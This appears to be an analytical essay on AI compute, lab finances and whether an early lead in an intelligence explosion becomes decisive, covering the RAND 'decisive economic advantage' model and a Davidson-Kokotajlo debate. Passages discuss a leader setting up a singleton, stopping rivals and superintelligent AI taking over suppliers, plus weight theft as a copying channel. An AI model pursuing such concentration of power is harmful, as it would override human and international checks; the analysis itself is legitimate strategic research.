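The AI Futures Project calls its assumptions conservative. It assumed that China would pool most of its chips within about a year, that export controls would stay leaky, and that American companies would hardly pool their chips. Relaxing any of these assumptions widens the American lead. But the result also depends on the leading American company's growth. If that company had only 10% of the world's compute, the Chinese project would match it.

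At the end of 2025, China could have come close to matching OpenAI's compute in a single project. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI compute then in operation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. China had about 2 million in total, so a project with two-thirds of them would have had about three-quarters as much compute as OpenAI.

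The gap has probably widened since. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold during the year, to roughly 7 million H100-equivalents. Estimates of China's total for late 2026 range from 1.7 to 3.6 million. A pooled Chinese project with two-thirds of that total would have 1.1 to 2.4 million, so OpenAI would have three to six times as much. This comparison mixes forecasts with estimates made by different methods, but it suggests that the original calculation was too favorable to China.

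China's leading AI companies also still looked like competitors in 2026. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) listed separately on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January. Between April and June, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai each released a new leading model, and Epoch AI scored the four models within four points of each other on its capabilities index. A secret national project could exist alongside these companies, so the forecast that pooling would begin in 2026 has not been confirmed or refuted.

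In the United States, companies have pooled some compute by renting it. In 2026, Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 had about half as much compute as xAI used at the end of 2025. A company whose models sell less well can earn more by renting its chips to a rival, so compute can move to the leader without any government order. But the owner can also take it back, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

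### How laboratories divide their compute

Even the largest AI companies can't devote all their chips to their best models. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but about half went to its cloud business, and the rest had to run recommendation systems as well as advanced AI. Meta divided its chips about equally between recommendations and advanced AI in mid-2025. As a result, OpenAI, which owns very little hardware, may have used more compute for advanced AI than either Google or Meta.

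| Laboratory | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation. Even if the US government merged all five into one project, most of the world's AI compute would remain outside it.

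Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about 10% of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, whose stock market filings disclosed their spending on research compute. Final training runs took about 23% of that spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Denain and Wu estimated these shares by working out how many calculations each final run needed and converting them into rental costs. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of calculations than of spending, because they often leave chips idle while researchers fix errors or wait for the next run.

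The table gives newer figures on how laboratories divide compute between research and customers. Tom's Hardware calculated the Anthropic figures from the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 for a planned sale of shares. The Anthropic rows leave out some compute, most of which goes to free use of Claude. The forecast is from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario.

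| Laboratory and period | Paying customers | Training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half (all users) | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 44% | At least 52% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% | At least 66% |
| Leading laboratory in 2027 (Dean's forecast) | About 20% (all users) | About 80% |

The share of its compute that a firm uses for research can matter as much as the number of chips it has. OpenAI had 46% more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. If OpenAI used half of its compute for research and Anthropic used 60%, OpenAI's advantage in research compute was about 22%.

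How companies divide compute between customers and research also affects the comparison with China, because a state project without customers could use all its chips for research. An American company that had 15–20% of the world's compute and used half of it to serve customers would have 7.5–10% left for research. That is no more than the pooled Chinese project's share in the AI Futures calculation. With Anthropic's split, the company would have 10–13% left. An American company with a modest lead in total compute could therefore have no lead in research compute unless it moved chips from serving customers to research.

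### Customers or research

Once AI systems can do research, a company has to choose between renting them out and using them itself. Anthropic already faces a version of this choice. It told investors that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, yet in the first half of 2026 it used more than twice as much compute for training, research and internal work as for paying customers.

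That choice was expensive. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue from $2.4 billion of compute for paying customers. After the cost of serving them, partner fees and marketing, it kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue, so each dollar of compute used for customers earned about $4.50 more than these costs. Additional sales would probably earn less, because the company would have to find less eager customers or lower its prices. But even at a third of the average return, moving 10 units of compute from research to customers would pay for 15 units later.

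Anthropic buys most of its compute 12–18 months ahead. If AI takes over most research within six months, money from additional customers will arrive too late to buy many chips for that research. The company could rent some at short notice, but usually at a higher price. If the takeover is three years away, selling more now could give Anthropic far more compute by then. A company that expects an early intelligence explosion should therefore use its chips for research, while one that expects a late explosion should first build up its business.

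A company can also serve customers now and move that compute into research later. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool for all uses. If it moved everything into research, it would have about 1.5 times as much research compute, and a company that started from an even split would have twice as much. Either company would lose its income from customers but still have to pay most of its chip bills. Some chips would also be hard to redirect. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 ran Claude through other companies' cloud services, and an AI company may not control such chips directly.

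Dean forecasts that at the end of 2027, the leading laboratory will need only about 6% of its compute to run a million copies of an AI researcher, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Their experiments will take 35%, and producing training data will take another 20%. The number of copies depends on large efficiency gains that Dean assumes will happen first. If he is right about the proportions, a company that diverts chips from its customers will use them mainly to run experiments.

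### How revenue buys chips

Customers also help pay for research. Better models bring in more revenue, the revenue buys chips, and the chips help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in one of their models, where higher output funds more compute and data, which eases the shortages that slow research. As in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, one weak step weakens the whole loop. For example, customers may pay little for a better model, or there may be no more chips to buy.

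In 2026, customers were willing to pay. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and, based on media reports, $16.8 billion in the third. Quarterly figures are normally unaudited, and Anthropic had not officially reported the third quarter.

Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was almost 15 times as high as a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was four times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The company made its first operating profit that quarter, close to $1 billion, but still had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year.

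Anthropic has used this growth to reserve chips for years ahead. Its largest contracts include:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases, from 2026 and 2027 | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $121 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $115 billion | 2026–2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
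| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2026–2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $45 billion | 2026–2033 | Only after a serious breach or for undelivered capacity |

Estimates of the total value of Anthropic's computing contracts vary. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $441 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion, from an earlier confidential prospectus, and a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion. The estimates treat fixed and optional spending differently, and the public prospectus leaves the total blank.

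Anthropic's revenue doesn't yet cover these plans. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's revenue was equivalent to about $46 billion a year in the second quarter and, reportedly, about $67 billion a year in the third. According to Hindustan Times, the share sale could raise as much as $100 billion, which would cover about a year of those five deals. Much of the money for chips therefore comes from investors who expect future revenue, so a company with a convincing plan can start buying chips before it has the best model.

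OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. The large cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending, which now takes most of their operating profits, by about 70% a year. But if AI models sell less well than expected, contracts for compute will become a financial burden. Understanding AI points out that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, possibly because demand for its products was nearing saturation.

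### Does the money entrench the leader?

Long contracts can shut out competitors, because a rival can't rent chips that Anthropic has already reserved. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Latecomers would then have few chips left to rent, and the two leaders' compute could grow only about as fast as the world's chip supply.

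A late intelligence explosion might therefore begin in a more concentrated industry than an early one. For countries, one might expect the opposite, because a delay gives followers time to build. But five years of such growth is unlikely. Epoch AI calculates that once the firms had used up the spare supply, global AI spending would have to more than double every year for them to keep quadrupling their compute.

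A richer company could also overtake the leader. Google owns far more chips than Anthropic rents, and its search and advertising businesses can pay for AI even when its models are not the best. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June but said the lead could be brief, because Google planned to raise $80 billion to expand. It also said one company was unlikely to take the whole market, since most large investors will back all the main competitors.

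Some of the leader's money goes to its rivals. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic and also compete with it. When Anthropic pays Google more than $100 billion for compute, Google can use the profits to buy chips for its own models.

Anthropic's rise shows that a follower can catch up. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, compared with OpenAI's $16.3 billion. But by September 2026, its Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, which ranked Meta third. Having compute didn't guarantee success either, as SpaceXAI ended up renting many of its chips to Anthropic.

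The feedback loop between revenue and chips therefore seems to favour a small group of very rich companies more than it favours whichever of them is first. Outsiders would find it hard to join the group, but its members can still overtake one another.

### How long companies stay ahead

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives some idea of how often the leading model changes. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times.

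At that pace, chips bought with a leading model's revenue typically arrive long after the model has lost its lead. If a laboratory buys compute 12–18 months ahead, the lead would change about seven to eleven times at the median rate before the chips arrive. A company therefore has to earn money from a series of good models to benefit from the loop.

But these are changes between models, and often the same company made both. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 took the lead from OpenAI's o1-mini. If we group Epoch AI's scores by company, OpenAI led for almost the whole year from June 2025 to June 2026, interrupted only by Google's Gemini 3 Pro for about three weeks. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had put Anthropic in first place for the first time since 2024.

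Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. ProPakistani gives Fable 5 a score of 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 160, but another version of Epoch AI's data puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. The margin of error is several points, so the two models were effectively tied. If Epoch AI counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would last somewhat longer.

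The record is still good evidence that a company can't easily turn a small lead into a lasting one under present conditions. Several laboratories have produced models of similar quality even though some had two or three times as much compute as others. The record is weaker evidence about countries, because American companies can overtake one another while all of them stay ahead of China.

None of these changes happened during an intelligence explosion, so we can't tell from them whether leads would be as short in one. A seven-week lead is small today because models improve slowly compared with how fast they might improve then. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the top score rose from 150 to 161, or about two points every seven weeks. If progress became ten times as fast, a company seven weeks behind would trail by about 20 points. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5.5 Pro and o3-mini,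 a small OpenAI model released 15 months earlier.

The index also mainly covers models that companies have released. A laboratory whose AI does most of its research might use its best model only internally, and rivals would not see how far ahead it was or when its lead began.

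## When an early lead grows and when it fades

During an intelligence explosion, the value of a head start depends on how much AI speeds up the leader's research. Whether that advantage lasts depends largely on what happens after the follower also automates its research.

### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose two laboratories improve their AI at the same pace, and one is six months ahead. The leader automates its research, which then runs s times as fast. Six months later, the follower reaches the point where the leader began to accelerate. By then the leader has made a further 6 × s months of progress, measured at the old pace. That is one year if s is 2, five years if s is 10 and 50 years if s is 100.

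The follower is still only six months behind, and if it now accelerates just as much, it will reach every stage six months after the leader did. But at any given moment the leader's systems are far better, and this gap in capability keeps growing if the pace of progress keeps rising. For example, if the pace doubles every three months, the progress made in six months, and therefore the capability gap, quadruples every six months.

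The gap shrinks if the acceleration ends early. Suppose the leader's research runs ten times as fast for only two months, until the easy improvements run out. When the follower reaches the point where the leader's acceleration began, the leader is 24 months of ordinary progress ahead (2 × 10 + 4) instead of 60. The follower then has its own two-month burst, which brings the gap back to six months. The leader is two years ahead for about four months, between the two bursts.

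A follower with more compute can also close the gap. If its research, once automated, runs k times as fast as the leader's, it catches up after 6 / (k − 1) months. The leader's speed, s, doesn't affect this time, because a faster explosion creates a larger gap but also lets the follower close it faster. In the earlier example of a late rival with five times the leader's compute, k was about 1.3 at ρ = -0.2 and 1.8 at ρ = -0.5, so the rival would catch up in about 20 months at -0.2 and in seven or eight at -0.5. These times assume that the leader doesn't speed up further.

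People who think that even a small lead becomes unbeatable usually deny that compute will keep limiting progress. In the view that Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, AI would overcome shortages of chips and energy. The pace of progress would then depend only on how good a developer's AI already is, so a follower could not make up for worse AI with more chips.

### One winner or several

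The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought that a project that reaches strong superintelligence months before any other may have a decisive strategic advantage. It could use those months to stop its rivals and set up a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker. This requires the leader to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in less time than the follower needs to catch up, and to act against its rivals before they do.

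Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, summarised the usual argument against this idea before disputing it. On this view, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. The transition would look more like the Industrial Revolution, with many projects growing together as they trade and copy one another. Several would always be close behind the leader and could form coalitions against it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group, the economist Robin Hanson raised a similar doubt in his review of Bostrom's book, questioning whether a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world.

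Kokotajlo argued from historical cases that gradual progress could still produce a decisive advantage, though he called this one argument among many. The arithmetic of head starts gives his conclusion some support, because even if many projects go through the transition close together in time, their capabilities can differ greatly if progress is fast enough. The reply to his argument is stronger on coalitions and copying, which could reduce the gap in time itself.

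### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) reframed the dispute as a question about economic feedback. An early lead fades if the follower's copying and investment close the gap faster than the leader's advantages widen it. If the gap keeps widening by itself, the leader has a decisive economic advantage. The term describes where the gap is heading, so a leader only slightly ahead can already have the advantage.

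The model compares a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs of countries. It tracks four gaps between them:

- technology (T), the quality of their AI
- deployment (D), how much of the economy's work AI does
- hardware (H), the capacity to run AI
- capital (K), other productive assets, such as buildings and machines

Together, these gaps determine Y, the gap in income per person. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. Zero means the two sides are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, 1.6 means five times as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one doubling and 16-fold after two.

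After the initial head start has faded, four equations connect the gaps:

yearly change in T = λT × T + β × (D or H, whichever is smaller)

yearly change in D = λD × D + γ × T − τ × (D − H, if D is larger)

yearly change in H = λH × H + μ × Y

Y = 0.3 × K + 0.7 × (T + D)

Each λ (lambda) describes how a gap changes on its own. If λ is negative, the gap fades; at -0.14, it halves in about five years. If λT is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. The other parameters describe how one gap affects another.

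| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λT | What the technology gap does by itself | -0.30 to 0.50 |
| λD | What the deployment gap does by itself | -0.36 to -0.09 |
| λH | What the hardware gap does by itself | -0.37 to -0.10 |
| β | How much the leader learns from using AI widely | 0 to 1 |
| γ (ρ in the original) | How much better AI speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
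| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Some of these ranges are based on data. Sytsma took the range for λD from the spread of smartphones and similar technologies, and the range for λH from how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ corresponds to spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, with the upper end similar to spending in a wartime mobilisation. Nobody has good evidence for β or γ, so their ranges run from no effect to a very strong one.

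If capital adjusts fast, investors immediately build the offices, machines and factories that the leader's higher productivity justifies, so K equals Y and the income gap is T + D. If capital adjusts slowly, K moves towards Y by 7–12% of the difference each year. When hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy as much AI as it would like, so H replaces D in the income equation.

### Four cases and their tipping points

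Fast or slow capital and abundant or scarce hardware make four cases. The table shows when a lead fades in each of them.

| Case | Capital | Hardware | The lead fades if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Abundant | λT + λD < 0 and λT × λD > β × γ |
| 2 | Fast | Scarce | τ > λD, λT + λH + μ < 0 and λT × (λH + μ) > β × μ |
| 3 | Slow | Abundant | Same as case 1 |
| 4 | Slow | Scarce | τ > λD, and the technology, hardware and capital gaps together die down |

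In case 1, better AI leads to wider use (γ), and wider use leads to better AI (β). Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. Copying and market saturation counteract it by shrinking both gaps. If each gap would shrink by about 20% a year on its own, λT × λD is 0.04. The gaps grow once β and γ both exceed 0.2, because β × γ is then greater than 0.04. The technology gap can therefore grow even though the follower keeps copying the leader's technology.

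In case 2, the leader can deploy more AI only by adding hardware. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use of AI. Wider use improves the AI, and better AI raises income. Sytsma calls this the hardware-reinvestment loop.

Slow capital delays the growth of the income gap but can't stop it. Case 3 has the same tipping point as case 1. For case 4, Sytsma applies the Hurwitz conditions, a standard stability test, to three gaps at once. Within the ranges in the table, they reduce to the same inequality as in case 2, λT × (λH + μ) > β × μ. The availability of hardware, unlike the speed of investment, therefore affects whether a lead fades.

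### What scarce hardware changes

Whether a hardware shortage helps the follower depends on how much the leader reinvests. The table below shows long-run rates for one example, calculated from Sytsma's equations for fast capital. The example sets all three λ to -0.15, β to 0.2 and γ to 0.4, the values Sytsma uses to illustrate a stable gap.

| Hardware | Reinvestment (μ) | What happens to the gaps |
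|---|---|---|
| Abundant | Any | They double every 5 years |
| Scarce | 0.01 | They halve every 7 years |
| Scarce | 0.05 | They halve every 32 years |
| Scarce | 0.1 | They double every 14 years |

With abundant hardware, the leader's advantage compounds until it is economically decisive. With scarce hardware and little reinvestment, the same lead fades within a couple of decades. At a reinvestment rate (μ) of 0.05, it still fades, but so slowly that the follower might hardly notice. At 0.1, the shortage protects the lead, because the richer side keeps buying capacity that the poorer side can't afford. Current spending on AI infrastructure is about 1% of world GDP, but a larger share of US GDP.

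The model starts with the leader at least level in technology, deployment and hardware, so it doesn't cover a late start in which the follower may have more chips. Extending the last row of the table to that case shows that compounding need not favour whoever has the best AI, because a feedback loop through hardware can amplify the follower's advantage as easily as the leader's. If hardware is the limit, the outcome depends on whether T + 2H is above or below zero. A leader whose AI is twice as good would eventually fall behind a rival with more than about 1.4 times its hardware, though the exact figures depend on the example.

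### How often the simulations end in dominance

Because nobody knows the true values, Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges above in a Monte Carlo simulation. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which its advantages in technology, deployment and hardware each grew by up to 1 a year on a natural-log scale before fading. Two years at the maximum rate would make the leader about seven times as strong in each respect. The results imply 4,000 simulations, 500 for each combination of head start and capital adjustment. Each simulation covered 20 years.

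| Head start | Capital | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

The leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's in 51% of all simulations. If the two start with equal incomes, a gap that large takes a difference in growth of about 26 percentage points a year for 20 years. In another 28%, the lead was growing, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer at the end. In the remaining 21%, the lead faded. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded, because whether a lead fades depends on the feedback loops, not the size of the lead.

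Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. The hardware-reinvestment loop drove 80 of the others, and the flywheel alone drove two. Leads that began with the flywheel usually ran into a hardware shortage and then needed reinvestment to keep growing. Simulations with an explosion took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap, and those without one usually took longer.

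Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage but not necessary. A country could also pull away through wide use of AI and heavy investment, even if AI does little to speed up its own development. Of the roughly 1,500 simulations without an explosion, the lead grew in more than 40% but reached 100-fold in only about 5%.

The first half is partly true by definition. A positive λT means that the technology gap grows by itself, so the lead must grow too. In reality, an intelligence explosion might not have this effect if the follower soon had one of its own or could copy the results.

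The 51% is not a probability either, because it depends on the range Sytsma chose for λT. Values were drawn evenly from -0.3 to 0.5, so about 62% of the simulations assumed a self-reinforcing technology gap from the start. Roughly 78% of these reached a 100-fold gap. Someone who sees only a 20% chance of a self-reinforcing gap should therefore expect a 100-fold gap in about 20% of cases. At a 50% chance, the figure would be about 42%.

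The top of the range for λT also rests on a doubtful calculation. Sytsma supposes that only the leader automates its research and that its software then improves four times as fast. Sytsma also assumes that half of this progress affects the quality of the leader's AI and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after copying. Under these assumptions, the technology gap grows by about 0.5 each year. But λT multiplies the existing gap instead of adding a fixed amount each year, so the two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A λT of 0.5 implies slower growth than the calculation does if the lead is smaller than this, and faster growth if it is larger.

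### What the follower can do about it

Sytsma also tested two strategies that the follower could adopt once the leader is five times as rich. In full-stack denial, the follower tries to slow the leader's AI progress and hardware purchases at the same time. In ecosystem containment, it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, procurement rules and limits on access to platforms. Sytsma applied these strategies only to simulations that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap.

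| Strategy | Strength | 100-fold gap avoided, with explosion | 100-fold gap avoided, without explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 67% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | Less than 1% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | Less than 1% | 14% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | Less than 1% | 19% |

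When strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one. Acting earlier helped during an explosion. Strong denial then worked in about a quarter of cases, but its success rate fell quickly as the gap grew.

Sytsma takes this as evidence that early action matters more than forceful action. That seems right for an explosion, but less so for a slower race. Without an explosion, strong denial worked almost as well after a moderate delay, and moving from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate. These figures come from only about 80 simulations.

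Denial works poorly during an explosion partly because the follower can lower λT only slightly. Medium denial lowers it by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, but λT averages 0.25 in the simulations with an explosion, so denial rarely removes the feedback that drives the gap. Halving the leader's research compute might have a much larger effect.

Full-stack denial also includes tight controls on advanced chips, and the United States can impose these on China much more easily than China can impose them on the United States. If the United States leads, China, as the follower, may be unable to use the most effective strategy in the model.

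Several simplifications limit what the model can show:

- AI can do everything human workers can. Sytsma finds that dropping this assumption would change the speed and size of the effects, but that a decisive economic advantage would still be possible.
- AI always does what its operators want, and nobody loses control of it.
- The parameters stay the same for 20 years, so an explosion never fizzles, and the follower never gains enough from automating its own research to change the feedback.
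- Hardware affects research only through deployment and income. A laboratory with more chips for experiments gets no direct benefit.
- Other countries don't form alliances against the leader, and governments react only through the two strategies that Sytsma tested.

The fourth simplification matters most for the timing of compute accumulation. The model can show how a lead in chips might grow once AI earns enough money, but not how many chips a laboratory needs to win a race between automated researchers.

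### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also pull ahead simply because larger economies grow faster after AI has automated most work, a possibility Tom Davidson examines in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls his conclusions speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth dramatically.

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size stays the same. An economy eight times as large as another is still eight times as large a century later. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more workers, who produce more output and build still more workers. In Davidson's simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy:

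Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's size at the start, t is time and k sets how strongly size affects growth. Suppose two economies start with sizes of 60 and 40. If the larger one initially grows by 10% a year, the smaller one initially grows by 6.7%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger one's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
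| 8 | 300 | 86 | 78% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The larger economy gains most of its dominance near the end, when it doubles within weeks. Forethought considers that pace plausible for an economy near the limits of technology. The formula makes the larger economy infinitely large in year 10, so actual growth must hit some limit before then. If growth hits that limit in year 8, the larger economy has 78% of the total rather than 98%, and the smaller one may still catch up.

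Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stopped trading, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can cut off everyone else without this risk. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70%. China might pass 50% if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up.

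Cutting off trade would greatly reduce output, since no country makes everything it needs. But if every country's output fell to a third, the relative sizes of their economies would stay the same. A country whose economy was about to start doubling every year might accept a temporary loss in return for lasting dominance. It might also threaten to stop trading to negotiate deals that preserved its lead.

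Forethought finds the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. Others can copy technologies that the leader has to invent. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by helping, for example, German factories to build robots. Germany would then have those robots and the next generation that they built. To prevent this, Washington would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, most likely by a bloc of democracies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries, or by a small group that had seized power.

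A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader claimed resources in space. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. A country with 90% of world output could claim most of the remaining energy before its rivals caught up, and it would then keep its advantage even without better technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of output could claim much more than 60% of those resources.

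A single company would have a harder time. If it had $1 trillion of physical capital and a nine-month monopoly on the best AI, it would have to double its capital every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. Forethought expected a doubling time of about a year just after AI reached human level. Davidson later thought a company's chances were better than this suggested, because its robots would need to double that quickly only after a software intelligence explosion had ended.

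The argument treats all output as one interchangeable good and leaves out military action. In the basic model, every country also gets the new AI at the same time, so it can't be used to predict how long a lead in AI itself would last.

### Could a small country hold off a large one?

Kokotajlo took up that question in the LessWrong comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He thought Davidson overestimated how quickly rivals could copy. If one country's superintelligent AI makes progress 100 times as fast as normal, he argued, human engineers elsewhere would still take months or years to figure out how its products work, by which time the products would be obsolete. Davidson replied that other countries would have powerful AI too, which would speed up copying as well as invention. They agreed that much depends on how far behind the followers' AI is.

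Kokotajlo then made the stronger claim that even Israel might outgrow the rest of the world if it had a six-month lead in a fast intelligence explosion and there was no war or embargo. In his first example, Israel had 5% of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much. He withdrew this example almost at once because he thought the United States would catch up "pretty fast with that compute advantage". In his revised example, Israel already had superintelligence and the United States was six months away from it.

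The research input formula in the section on fixed chips suggests why the original example fails. To match a rival with ten times its compute, Israel would need software about 100 times as efficient as the rival's if ρ is 0, and about 800 times as efficient if ρ is -0.2. If ρ is -0.5, no software lead would be enough.

Davidson estimated that six months in the explosion described in *AI 2027* would be worth about a millionfold increase in effective compute. If all of this came from software, it would be enough at ρ = 0 and at ρ = -0.2. But the leading company in the AI Futures Project's forecasts has three to four times as much compute as Israel would have in this example. With less compute, Israel would improve its software more slowly, so it probably couldn't build the same lead in six months. In the revised example, Israel has already crossed the hardest stretch, and compute matters less.

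Even then, Israel would have to turn better AI into physical production before the United States caught up. Davidson pointed out that once the explosion fizzled, other countries would get AI about as good. If factories and robots took many more years to multiply, those countries would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so the leader might own more than half of the world's useful industry by the time others had comparable AI. He compared a six-month lead at 100 times normal speed to a 50-year lead in military technology, and noted that a 20-year lead has arguably been decisive over the past century. At 40 times normal speed, a six-month lead would be worth 20 years.

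Davidson agreed that a leader that gained over half of the world's physical capital within six months of the end of the software explosion could outgrow everyone else, but he doubted that robots and factories could double in under three months that soon. He also thought that companies such as ASML and TSMC could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo replied that superintelligent AI might bypass these companies by hiring away their staff, buying from their suppliers or taking them over.

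Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objected that economic size doesn't overcome nuclear deterrence. The American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, though he thought a large enough technological lead might eventually overcome that deterrence.

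## How quickly rivals can copy a leader's methods and models

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how long a leader could stay ahead of rivals who copy its inventions. AI companies currently copy one another within months. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories soon had similar models. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, used about a tenth as much training compute as o1, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), though the estimate of o1's compute is speculative.

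If rivals could still copy this quickly during an intelligence explosion, an early lead would be worth much less. But copying software is easier than amassing chips, and rivals need chips both to train a copied design and to run a copied model.

### What each channel gives a follower

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. A follower that gets them can run the model without training it, but one that learns only the method has to do its own training run.

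| Channel | What the follower gets | Compute it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Methods, and proof that they work | Its own tests and a full training run |
| Hiring | Unpublished methods, and knowledge of what failed | Fewer tests and a full training run |
| Theft of methods | Code and training recipes | A full training run |
| Theft of weights | The finished model | Enough to run it |
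| Open release | The finished model, legally | Enough to run it |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities | A model of its own to train, and more training afterwards |

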